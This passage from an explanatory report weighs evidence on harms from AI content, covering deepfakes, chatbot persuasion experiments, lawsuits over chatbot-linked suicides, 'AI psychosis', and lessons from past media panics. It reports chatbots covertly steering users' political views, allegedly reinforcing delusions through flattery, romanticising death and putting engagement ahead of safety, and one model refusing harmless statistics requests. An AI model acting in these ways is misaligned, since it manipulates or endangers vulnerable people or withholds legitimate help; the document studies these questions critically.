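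Some of the answers are forecasts, though. An analyst applying the questions to the Connolly video could answer yes to the first with certainty. The second answer would be a guess based on view counts, and the third a guess about what her supporters would do on Friday. A reasonable analyst might have answered yes to each and recorded a substantive potential for harm, even though Connolly went on to win. That rating would not have been a mistake, because it concerned potential harm, not observed harm.

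Full Fact could do that with its own list. If researchers traced what followed each item and found real damage after many of the 46 and hardly any of the 66, there would be some reason to trust the model. If they found it about equally often in both groups, the ratings would be no better than guesswork. An independent study of an earlier trial of the model on 100 claims said that records of this kind would help investigate its "external validity", meaning whether the ratings match events. It also warned that different people would find it hard to apply the model consistently.

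Full Fact acknowledges that its sample was not random either, so the 41% describes only the 112 items it collected, not AI-made falsehoods in general. Repeating the figure as "four in ten AI fakes do harm" would misstate both the sample and the kind of harm.

### Persuasion by chatbot

Other researchers have directly measured effects on political views, using chatbots rather than fake videos. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading chatbots persuaded people better than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots with skilled people. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a persuader and then rated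 their agreement again.

Compared with a control group that chatted about something unrelated to politics, randomly recruited people moved their partners' views by 4.7 points out of 100, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and chatbots by about 13. When the researchers made a chatbot write as briefly and slowly as a human, it did only as well as debaters who had trained against it. In a separate test, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity, and the chatbot raised donations by about 21p on average, compared with 7p for the canvassers.

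These results weaken one part of the reassuring conclusion about AI and elections, Simon and Altay's 2025 claim that chatbots were not necessarily more persuasive than the best existing messages. However, the chatbots' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, compared with 0.4 points remaining from the human persuaders.

Participants in these experiments also had to hold the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had used it normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a version with secret instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal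 basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

After eight weeks, the secret persuasion had moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a plausible range from −1.6 to 3.7. On a finer scale built from three questions, the effect was just large enough to distinguish from zero. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot throughout and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved support by 21 points.

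The secret version raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. Even people who got the message changed their views far less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is a weak argument. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

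The 21-point figure may overstate the lasting effect, since the researchers measured it right after the conversation. If the effect faded at the rate Hackenburg and colleagues found, about 3 points would remain after several months. This is a rough estimate, because the two experiments covered different issues in different countries. The 1-point figure might understate what a more determined company could do. Velez and colleagues point out that small effects can matter in a close election.

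### What the experiments say about fake images

Neither experiment used fake images. Hackenburg and colleagues tested arguments, and the chatbots seem to have succeeded mainly by making many claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. A short clip makes one or two claims and cannot answer objections, so the 13-point effect is very weak evidence about deepfakes.

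One of their findings may also apply to deepfakes. Participants' sense that a persuader had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false (r = 0.05). If people can't catch falsehoods during a 14-minute discussion, they probably won't do much better with a convincing video that they scroll past in seconds. This makes it more likely that a fake will fool people, but being fooled may not change how they vote.

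The experiment by Velez and colleagues is more useful on reach, because it supports Simon and Altay's argument that people have to see content before it can persuade them. But the chatbot in the experiment could try to persuade users only after they mentioned money or work, whereas a social network can show a video to people who never asked for it. So the 1-point effect is not an estimate for deepfakes either.

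An experiment on deepfakes could randomly assign volunteers to watch either a forged bulletin about an invented candidate or a genuine bulletin, then show half of each group a correction the next day. Researchers would learn how many people believed the forgery and how many still did after the correction, but they would have to guess at the effect on a real vote.

It is too early to judge how deepfakes affected the American midterms of November 2026. Simon and Altay's review of 2024 came out eight months after that year's presidential vote. *Countdown to the Midterms* (Linzer and Harper, 2025) warned that the lack of catastrophe in 2024 "should not be mistaken for stability". *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that by August 2026 millions of people were using chatbots to find and create election information.

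People still rarely discussed politics with chatbots. About 0.7% of conversations on the platform that Velez and colleagues built concerned the midterms. They also cite figures from Anthropic showing that, in the last week of September, about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude were about elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for advice on how to vote. Both sets of figures end about five weeks before polling day, so they miss the period when voters pay most attention and when a forged withdrawal like Connolly's would leave the least time for a correction.

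## Chatbots, self-harm and delusions

A chatbot writes new replies for each user, unlike a forged news bulletin, which is the same for everyone who watches it. Some of those users are in despair. Since 2024, bereaved families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that chatbot replies contributed to a suicide. Psychiatrists have also described patients whose delusions grew during long chats. People in the United States and Canada who are thinking about suicide can call or text 988, and those in Britain and Ireland can call Samaritans on 116 123.

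### The Garcia and Raine cases

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in early 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app in which users chat with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the app let her son form an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot and withdraw from his family, according to Clare Duffy's CNN report on the settlement (2026). She also alleged that the app did not respond adequately when he began to write about harming himself.

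In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case go ahead. When deciding whether a case can proceed, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether the law offers a remedy, so her ruling did not address what caused the death. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about "ideas or expressions within the app". According to the Free Speech Center, she was "not prepared" to hold that chatbot output was speech "at this stage", though she accepted that users have a right to receive it.

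The case ended without a trial, so no jury weighed the evidence. In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle with Garcia and settled four other cases, on terms that were not immediately available. The court dismissed her suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

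Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued that August. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his messages had become but kept the conversation going because the company put engagement ahead of safety (complaint summarised in Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, Bloomberg Law, 2025).

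Both accounts of the chats could be accurate. A long log can contain 100 referrals to a helpline and also a few replies that made things worse. Writing about its product in general, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can break down in long conversations, and that its filters had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less severe than it was.

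In February 2026 a judge coordinated 12 wrongful-death suits against OpenAI in California's state courts and paused them until a trial judge took over, MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports. The order, *Order Re* (2026), lists the Raine case. By August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By December he was handling 33 suits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

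A central question in those suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable without proof of carelessness, so OpenAI argues that it provides a service. Courts have disagreed on the same question about social media. The National Law Review contrasts a California judge who found Facebook "more akin to a service" with a federal court that examined each disputed feature separately.

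### How many deaths to expect anyway

Nearly a third of American teenagers say they use chatbots daily, according to a Pew survey that Duffy cites. About 1,800 Americans aged 10 to 17 died by suicide in 2017, before these chatbots existed. If the number were the same today and chatbots had no effect on anyone, roughly 500 of those who died would still have been daily users, and many would have left behind chats about how they felt.

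Michael Stackpole's calculation for Dungeons & Dragons gives a far larger number of expected suicides when applied to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025, and about 9 people in every 100,000 worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, some 72,000 users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. The list of lawsuits could look exactly the same whether ChatGPT caused 1,000 more deaths or prevented 1,000.

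The American suicide rate fell slightly as chatbots spread, from 14.2 per 100,000 in 2022 to 13.7 in 2024, which makes a very large effect unlikely. But the country has nearly 50,000 suicides a year, and in national statistics an effect of a few hundred deaths either way could not be told apart from changes with other causes.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* puts this at about 1.2 million people a week. Many people took OpenAI's estimate as a measure of the danger.

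Judging whether 0.15% is high requires knowing what share of people would be in that state in an ordinary week. In one American survey, 4% of adults had seriously considered suicide in the previous year, and about 1% had made a plan. The weekly share depends on how long such thoughts and plans last.

| Assumption | Expected share in any one week |
|---|---|
| 4% consider suicide, for one week of the year | 0.08% |
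| 4% consider suicide, for two weeks | 0.15% |
| 4% consider suicide, for four weeks | 0.31% |
| 1% make a plan, for one week | 0.02% |
| 1% make a plan, for eight weeks | 0.15% |

OpenAI's figure is therefore about what one would expect if people who consider suicide did so for two weeks a year and always mentioned it to ChatGPT. It looks high if one counts only people with a plan and assumes that most of them plan for just a few days. Even then, the reason may be that unhappy people turn to ChatGPT more than others do. The American survey is also an imperfect guide to users in other countries, many of whom are younger.

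The company's detection software adds more uncertainty. OpenAI explains that because such conversations are rare, it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough of the real ones. Suppose 0.1% of users show these signs, and the software catches four fifths of them but also wrongly flags 7 in every 10,000 other users. The measured rate would then be 0.15%, and nearly half of the people flagged would be false alarms.

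So a great many people in danger may be reading ChatGPT's replies, although the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. If bad replies led to one extra death a week among every 10,000 of those 1.2 million people, that would be 120 deaths a week, or more than 6,000 a year, though good replies might prevent as many.

### What a transcript adds

Patricia Pulling and her son's classmates disagreed about what had happened in his Dungeons & Dragons game, and nobody could replay the game to find out. A chatbot company usually has a record of every message, so both sides in a lawsuit can read what the chatbot sent and when.

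The game's rulebooks were also the same for every player, whereas a chatbot's replies depend on what the user has just written, including any sign of distress. Prominent newspaper coverage of a suicide can lead vulnerable readers to imitate it, but the coverage doesn't change in response to an individual reader.

Transcripts still need careful reading. Charbel Habib, from Lebanon, is suing OpenAI over the death of his 15-year-old son, Mathias, in April 2026. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reports that he told reporters the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That count is weak evidence, because both words are common in discussions of ancient ethics and, according to Focal News, Mathias had mentioned a book about the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. The lawsuit's more serious allegations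 are that ChatGPT romanticised death after Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts, and that it did not end the conversation.

Lawyers on each side quote the messages that help them, so a judge or jury needs the whole log. Even the whole log leaves out most of the person's life, so it can show that a reply was dangerous but not whether the person would have lived without that reply.

### Testing the replies

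Anyone can send a chatbot the same message a hundred times and count the bad answers, which was not possible with a game of Dungeons & Dragons. In 2025 Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk of 30 questions about suicide, then put each question 100 times to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. None of the three directly answered the questions that the clinicians rated most dangerous, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered the safest ones. For questions of intermediate risk, how often the chatbots answered did not track the clinicians' ratings. Gemini often refused even harmless requests for statistics.

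The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which later counted Grok's sexualised images, reported a less reassuring result the same summer. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds, collected 1,200 answers from ChatGPT to 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of them harmful. The group campaigns for tighter regulation, wrote the prompts to probe for failures and rated the answers itself. It also used the interface for software developers, which may lack some of the app's protections. The test showed that dangerous answers were easy to get, but it didn't measure how often real teenagers got them.

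Tests that ask a single question miss the problem OpenAI admitted, which appears in long conversations. Joshua Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 scenarios of 12 messages each, in which a simulated user slowly becomes more deluded, and ran them on eight AI models. In 51 of the 128 conversations (40%), the model never suggested getting help or intervened in any other way. The models differed widely, so the risk seems to depend largely on how a company trains its system.

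Few tests of chatbots compare their responses with people's. In one that did, Jared Moore and colleagues at Stanford put messages expressing delusions, suicidal thoughts and other symptoms to AI models and a small group of therapists. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80%.

Early in 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, tested ChatGPT Health, a version of the chatbot for medical questions. A banner with crisis contacts appeared every time an imaginary patient described suicidal thoughts, but it appeared in none of 16 attempts when the researchers added normal laboratory results to the same description. A doctor would be unlikely to make that mistake, and nobody would have predicted it from the company's safety policy.

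OpenAI has also published its own tests, in which clinicians compared 630 answers to difficult messages about self-harm and suicide. They found 52% fewer undesirable answers from a new version of GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. On a separate automated test, the new version complied with the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI deliberately chose messages that were likely to cause failures, so the remaining 9% doesn't show how many of the 1.2 million people flagged each week get a bad answer. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71% to 77% of answers.

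All these tests measure potential harm. They record what a chatbot writes to a person in distress, but nobody has measured how much a better answer lowers that person's risk. The results also go out of date quickly, and companies have already replaced most of the models tested.

### "AI psychosis"

Journalists and some psychiatrists use "AI psychosis", which is not a recognised diagnosis, to describe delusions or mania that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use. The proposed explanation is that chatbots reinforce delusions by agreeing with users, because companies train them partly on people's ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly. If someone says his neighbours are spying on him, an agreeable chatbot might ask for more details, where a friend might tell him they aren't.

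In 2025, Joseph Pierre and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, reported the case of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The doctors read her chat logs, in which the chatbot had told her, "You're not crazy." She had also been going without sleep and taking a prescribed stimulant, both of which can bring on psychosis. She recovered, then relapsed after she stopped her antipsychotic medicine, restarted the stimulant and again lost sleep.

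The *New York Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In a federal lawsuit, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself in 2025, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. A judge refused to pause the suit while a similar one proceeds in state court, Courthouse News reports. The ruling concerned which court should hear the dispute and did not address what caused the deaths.

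In Denmark, Søren Østergaard and colleagues searched the clinical notes of about 54,000 psychiatric patients in one region for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whose use seemed to have had potentially harmful consequences, most often delusions. The true number is probably higher, since doctors who don't ask about chatbots are unlikely to mention them in their notes. But the notes cannot show whether these patients would have had the same problems without a chatbot. For example, people in the early stages of mania often stay up all night talking or writing, and many will now do so with a chatbot.

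OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, and at that rate more than 2.5 million ChatGPT users would have it. OpenAI's estimate is therefore not evidence that psychosis or mania is more common among ChatGPT users than in the general population.

Surveys have mostly asked about more common problems. Roy Perlis and colleagues surveyed more than 20,000 American adults in 2025 and found that people who used generative AI daily had about 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Each person was surveyed only once, so the depression may have come before the AI use.

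The case reports are good evidence that chatbots have sometimes reinforced a delusion, because the chat logs include the chatbots' replies, but they are weak evidence that chatbots are making more people psychotic. Researchers could test the second claim by using national health registers to check whether first admissions for psychosis rose faster after 2022 in the age groups that took up chatbots most.

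### Loneliness and dependence

The largest early experiment on everyday use came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or in one of two voices, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. People assigned personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those assigned open-ended ones, but less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Voice seemed better than text at first, but the advantage faded among heavy users.

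Newspapers paid more attention to another result, that people who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But participants chose how long to spend, so this result is a correlation, like one from a survey, and lonely people may have talked more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it can compare ways of using ChatGPT but cannot show whether using it at all makes people lonelier.

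In experiments by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, a conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos. In a further study lasting a week, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation. These studies were too short to show whether using a companion for a year would reduce the time people spend with friends.

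### Chatbots built for therapy

There is better evidence that chatbots designed to treat mental illness help people than that ordinary chatbots harm them, partly because researchers can ethically run trials of a treatment. In 2025 Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth published the first randomised trial of a therapy chatbot based on generative AI, Therabot, which they had built themselves. They recruited 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, gave about half of them access for four weeks and put the rest on a waiting list.

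Among people with depression, scores on a 27-point scale fell by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and by 2.6 points in the waiting group. The university's headline figure, a 51% average reduction in symptoms, counts the whole fall, although the waiting group's improvement suggests that about two fifths of it would have happened without Therabot. Symptoms of anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot.

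A treatment can easily look better than a waiting list, because people who are waiting get no attention and know it. Staff also read the messages during the trial, and they stepped in 15 times over concerns about a participant's safety and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The trial tested a supervised system built for the purpose, so its results don't show that ChatGPT has the same benefit.

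Older trials mostly tested simpler chatbots, many of which chose from scripted replies. In 2023, Han Li and colleagues pooled 15 randomised trials and found moderate reductions in depression and distress, but no clear gain in overall well-being.

Many young people already use chatbots that weren't built for mental health support. In another survey by McBain and colleagues, about one in eight Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for advice when sad, angry or nervous, and 93% of those found the advice helpful. In a separate survey of about 1,000 students who used Replika, a companion app, 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. Nobody knows how many of the 30 would have attempted suicide without the app, so the number is weak evidence of lives saved, though defenders of chatbots sometimes quote it that way. The list of deaths has the same weakness.

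### What companies and states have done

A week after the Raine suit, OpenAI said it would start sending conversations that show acute distress to models that follow its safety rules more consistently, and would strengthen protections for teenagers (Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025)). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued the company, as Florida had done in June. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. A court can test much of that charge by comparing the company's advertising with its internal documents, without first deciding how many deaths ChatGPT caused.

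Character.AI went further in autumn 2025, when it announced that users under 18 would no longer be able to have back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The rule protects teenagers from conversations like Setzer's, but it also takes away whatever comfort others got from the app, and some will get round it by lying about their age.

The rule could also serve as a natural experiment, because 17-year-olds lost their conversations while 18-year-olds kept theirs. Researchers could compare loneliness, sleep and emergency department visits in the two groups before and after the change, though they would need the company's records to identify the heavy users. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its business up for sale (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026)).

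## How far the past cases can guide judgement of a new claim

Research mostly failed to bear out four of the six older warnings about the media, and it supported the other two.

| Case | Supposed victims | Supposed route | Evidence offered | What later research found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and horror comics | Children in general | Confusion about right and wrong; copying crimes | Clinic cases without a comparison group | No good evidence of an effect on crime; some of the case notes did not match the published accounts | Industry code in the US; laws in Canada and Britain |
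| Dungeons & Dragons | Teenage players | Curses, occultism, losing touch with reality | Lists of deaths | Far fewer deaths on the lists than players' normal suicide rate would produce; studies of players too small to settle much | US regulators declined to require warning labels |
| "Video nasties" | Children and victims of crime | Imitation; getting used to cruelty | An unreliable survey and trial reports | Young offenders watched much the same as other pupils | British laws in 1984 and 1994 |
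| Violent video games | Young players and their victims | Practice; aggressive thoughts | Laboratory tests and one-time surveys | Effects on mild aggression between zero and about r = 0.08; no sign of more violent crime | US age ratings; the Supreme Court struck down California's sales ban |
| Suicide coverage | People already at risk | Imitating a reported suicide | Death records before and after news stories | About 13% more suicides after reports of a celebrity's | Guidelines for journalists |
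| Smoking in films | Young people who had not smoked | Trying a cigarette | Surveys that followed the same children | About 39% more likely to start, though part of that may have other causes | Health messages in Indian films; campaigns for adult ratings |

### Questions to put to a new claim

Suppose newspapers report that AI-made videos of impossible stunts are making boys reckless. This example is invented, but it resembles many real claims, and the past cases suggest four questions to ask about any such claim.

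- **Who is harmed?** "Boys" is too broad, because some boys are always getting hurt. Boys aged 10 to 15 who watch the stunt videos are a group that researchers could find and count.
- **What specific act does the content lead to?** Recklessness could mean anything from cycling without a helmet to skipping school. If the videos show people jumping off garage roofs, falls from roofs should rise more than other injuries.
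- **What is the comparison group?** If most boys watch the videos, most boys with broken ankles will have watched them. Researchers need the injury rate among boys who did not watch, or among similar boys before the videos appeared. A faked sexual image of a real person needs no comparison group.
- **Is there an independent record?** Hospitals log falls whether or not anyone suspects the videos. If a doctor who already blames the videos decides which injuries they caused, the count will mostly reflect the doctor's opinion.

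A claim with good answers to the four questions can be tested, but it may still be false. The claim about violent games does fairly well on all four, yet the estimated effect shrank as the measurements improved. The claim about smoking in films does worse on the last question, because researchers relied mainly on what young people reported about themselves, but it has held up better. It is also easy to write questions that fit six cases when the outcomes are already known. A fairer test would be to apply the questions to current alarms, write down the answers and check them in twenty years.

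### How far evidence should change a belief

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the evidence's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The numbers in the example below are illustrative.

Suppose the odds that the stunt videos injure boys start at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. A doctor then publishes a case series of injured boys who had watched them. If the videos do cause injuries, somebody would almost certainly have compiled such a list, say 96 times in 100. But with millions of boys watching, somebody would probably have compiled one even if the videos caused no injuries, say 80 times in 100. The likelihood ratio is 96 ÷ 80 = 1.2, so the odds rise to 1.2 to 4, a probability of 23%.

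A strong preregistered study could much more easily have found no effect. Suppose it would detect a real effect 90 times in 100 and would report one that doesn't exist 15 times in 100, 5 through luck and 10 through some unmeasured third factor. Its likelihood ratio is 90 ÷ 15 = 6, so prior odds of 1 to 4 become 6 to 4, a probability of 60%.

| Starting odds | Probability before | After the case series (ratio 1.2) | After the strong study (ratio 6) |
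|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 20% | 23% | 60% |
| Even | 50% | 55% | 86% |

A sceptic who started at odds of 1 to 4 and a worried parent who started at even odds are still 32 percentage points apart after reading the doctor's list. The strong study moves both of them a long way but leaves them 26 points apart. A second independent study of the same strength would bring the sceptic to 90% and the parent to 97%.

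Reassuring evidence works the same way. If the strong study had found no effect, the two probabilities would have fallen to about 3% and 11%. But a study as small as the one that compared 20 Dungeons & Dragons players with 76 students might detect a real effect only 10% of the time, and report a nonexistent one 5% of the time. If such a study finds no effect, a probability of 20% falls only to 19%.

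Multiplying ratios is valid only when the pieces of evidence are independent. Ten independent lists would together count for about as much as the strong study, because 1.2 to the tenth power is about 6.2. Ten newspapers reporting the same list add no evidence. Euronews ran headlines in three languages about the violent cartoon vegetables on TikTok, but they were all based on one commentary. Even lists from ten different doctors would not be fully independent, because the fact that most boys watch the videos would make all ten easy to compile.

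### Where the starting odds come from

A list of past media panics is a poor guide to whether a new alarm is false, because it includes only alarms that failed. Warnings that proved right, such as those about cigarettes and leaded petrol, go into the history of public health instead. Many people still reason from such a list that AI-generated content will probably turn out fine, as novels, radio, comics and video games did. Judging alarms only by the ones that failed is like the mistake Fredric Wertham made when he looked mainly at children in trouble and concluded that comics were dangerous.

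Newport, who wrote *Digital Minimalism*, criticizes the argument that smartphones will turn out to be harmless because some earlier technologies that worried people did. That would follow only if every feared technology had proved harmless, and he names nuclear weapons, unregulated industrial food and television as exceptions, of which television is the most debatable. The blog Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about people who answer warnings about AI by recalling that coffee once caused alarm too. The coffee story reminds listeners of other worries that proved unfounded, but many worries proved justified.

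A fairer list would include both valid and false alarms. Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews work by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who used decades of hindsight to judge 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, collected earlier by Edward Lawless. Mazur found that 18 were valid and 13 were not, which would give starting odds slightly better than even that a new alarm is valid. This list is not a random sample either, because Lawless chose the cases from more than 200 episodes without closely following any criteria. The cases also concerned physical hazards, not stories or pictures.

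Mazur also looked for clues, visible at the time, to whether a warning was right. Warnings were more often right when they came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government agent or a citizens' group. They were also more often right when the news was not already full of other health scares. Hype by journalists or sources made no difference, which counts against treating heated language as a sign of a panic.

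The clue about sources sorts most of the six media cases correctly. Patricia Pulling ran a citizens' group, and newspapers and MPs led the campaign against horror videos. The studies of suicide coverage and smoking in films were ordinary research. Wertham worked in hospitals but first published his claim in a popular magazine. The clue fails for violent games, because university psychologists produced much of the research that supported the larger effects. Mazur's own list also includes an important exception. Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT as a citizen rather than a research scientist, and her readers already remembered a false alarm about cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide.

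In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner collected 88 cases in health and the environment in which somebody had claimed that the authorities overreacted. They checked each case against scientific reviews and accepted only four as false positives, meaning that the government had acted against a risk that did not exist. The four were the American response to swine flu in 1976 and measures concerning the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. The evidence pointed to a real risk in about a third of the 88 cases, and the science was unsettled in another third.

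They concluded that false positives are "few and far between", largely because they defined them narrowly. They counted a case only if a government had taken regulatory action and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was absent. This excluded the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which caused great public concern but led to no regulation.

Under the same definition, few if any of the four failed media alarms would count as false positives. American regulators took no action against Dungeons & Dragons, and publishers wrote the Comics Code themselves. Britain did pass a law about horror videos, but nobody has established with high confidence that the films were harmless to every child. People can arrive at almost any starting odds by choosing which list of past cases to consult. When the only evidence is a case series, their conclusion depends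 almost entirely on those odds.

### Small effects on very large audiences

As with suicide, a tiny effect on a rare outcome can matter when the audience is huge. Suppose 100 million people watch some kind of AI video, and 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would normally die of a particular cause each year. If the videos raised each viewer's risk by 2%, they would cause 200 more deaths a year.

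The same arithmetic magnifies mistakes. If a flawed study overstated the risk by 2%, the calculation would still give 200 deaths when the true number was zero. Multiplying a small estimate by a large audience therefore requires more confidence in that estimate.

The calculation also assumes that a slight risk to many people does as much harm as a large risk to a few. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences made that argument about radiation and genetic mutations in the 1950s. Mazur writes in *Looking Back, X-rays* that the committee claimed more than experiments had shown. The assumption seems even less safe for media. Suicide coverage seems to affect mainly readers who are already at risk, so doubling the audience by adding contented people may do no more harm.

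The kind of harm being added up also matters. Two hundred deaths are a serious harm even if the risk to each person is small. A small average increase in shoving among millions of children would mean many more shoves, but they would not add up to a murder.

### The costs of each mistake

How sure we need to be of a claim before acting on it depends on how burdensome the action is. Suppose a measure would be equally burdensome whether or not the claim is true, and would prevent all the harm if it is. If the claim has a 23% chance of being true, the measure is worth taking when the harm would be at least about 4.3 times as great as the burden. At 60%, about 1.7 times is enough. A doctor's list might therefore justify a warning label on stunt videos, or a check before they reach a children's app, but could hardly justify a ban on all AI-made video.

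According to the publisher of Mazur's book, authorities who act quickly on a warning that turns out to be false waste money, frighten people needlessly, lose credibility and become less able to deal with the next risk. *Technopanics and A Tech Precautionary Principle* (2012) says that such panics often draw attention away from far more serious risks. The Dungeons & Dragons theory did this in the search for James Dallas Egbert.

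Ignoring a true warning can lead to deaths. If Viennese editors had dismissed the advice on reporting suicides as a panic, more people would probably have died on the underground.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* describes the costs of prevention as usually tangible and often short-term, and the costs of failing to act as vaguer and later. That helps explain why governments took so long to act on asbestos after the first credible warning in 1898. With media, the reverse is often true. A bereaved mother on television makes the harm of doing nothing very visible, while nobody can count the horror comics that artists never drew after 1954.

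The law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) worries most about laws that come too early. *Law Proofing the Future* argues that lawmakers marvel at each new technology, then fear it, then regulate it. The resulting statutes can lock in early designs, discourage experiments and protect the biggest companies. He would rather courts applied general rules on fraud, injury and contract, and that changes to the law were "rare, modest, and general". Britain's video law supports him in part, since it helped larger distributors at the expense of small ones.

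Dickinson's best argument could hold even if the fears are true, because general law might be the better remedy for a real harm too. But general law works slowly and may not establish what caused the harm, as in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI.

### Who calls it a moral panic, and why

In late 2023, just before an international AI safety summit in Britain, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told a London audience that he remembered the "moral panic about video games" in the 1980s. He said there had been others about radio, the bicycle and the internet. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*, reports that Clegg also warned against regulating AI too early. Meta had released its own AI model, Llama 2, that July.

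His better argument was that people had predicted ten years earlier that driverless vehicles would put every truck driver out of work within a decade, yet America was short of truck drivers. Anyone could at least check this prediction about AI, although it was about jobs and not harmful content.

PC Gamer answered that Clegg represented a company with a big interest in AI, and that no 8-bit video game could fake a public figure making inflammatory remarks. The magazine also recalled little official demand for regulating games in the 1980s. That demand came later, when American senators threatened a law in 1993.

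Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro made a longer case in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. They describe a cycle in which fears rise, peak and fade as the public gets used to a technology, and they ask policymakers to pause any new law aimed directly at generative AI. Their cycle resembles Orben's, but she did not treat the fading of a fear as proof that it was wrong. Their three main examples are printed books, recorded sound and films, and they think the fears were overblown in all three.

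They concede that some risks were real and that society and markets "often adapted to mitigate risks". This weakens their argument, because societies adapt partly by making rules. In their own account, the American musicians' union banned its members from making recordings in 1942, and ended the ban after a Senate hearing in return for royalties. The musicians' fears subsided partly because of those royalties.

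Grady and Castro also object to a newspaper report about a man who died by suicide after talking to a chatbot, saying that it implied a causal link and repeated claims from the nineteenth-century alarm over novels. They were right that a single death could not show such a link. But the resemblance to old fears about novels is not evidence against one, and later research did find that prominent coverage of a suicide can lead to others.

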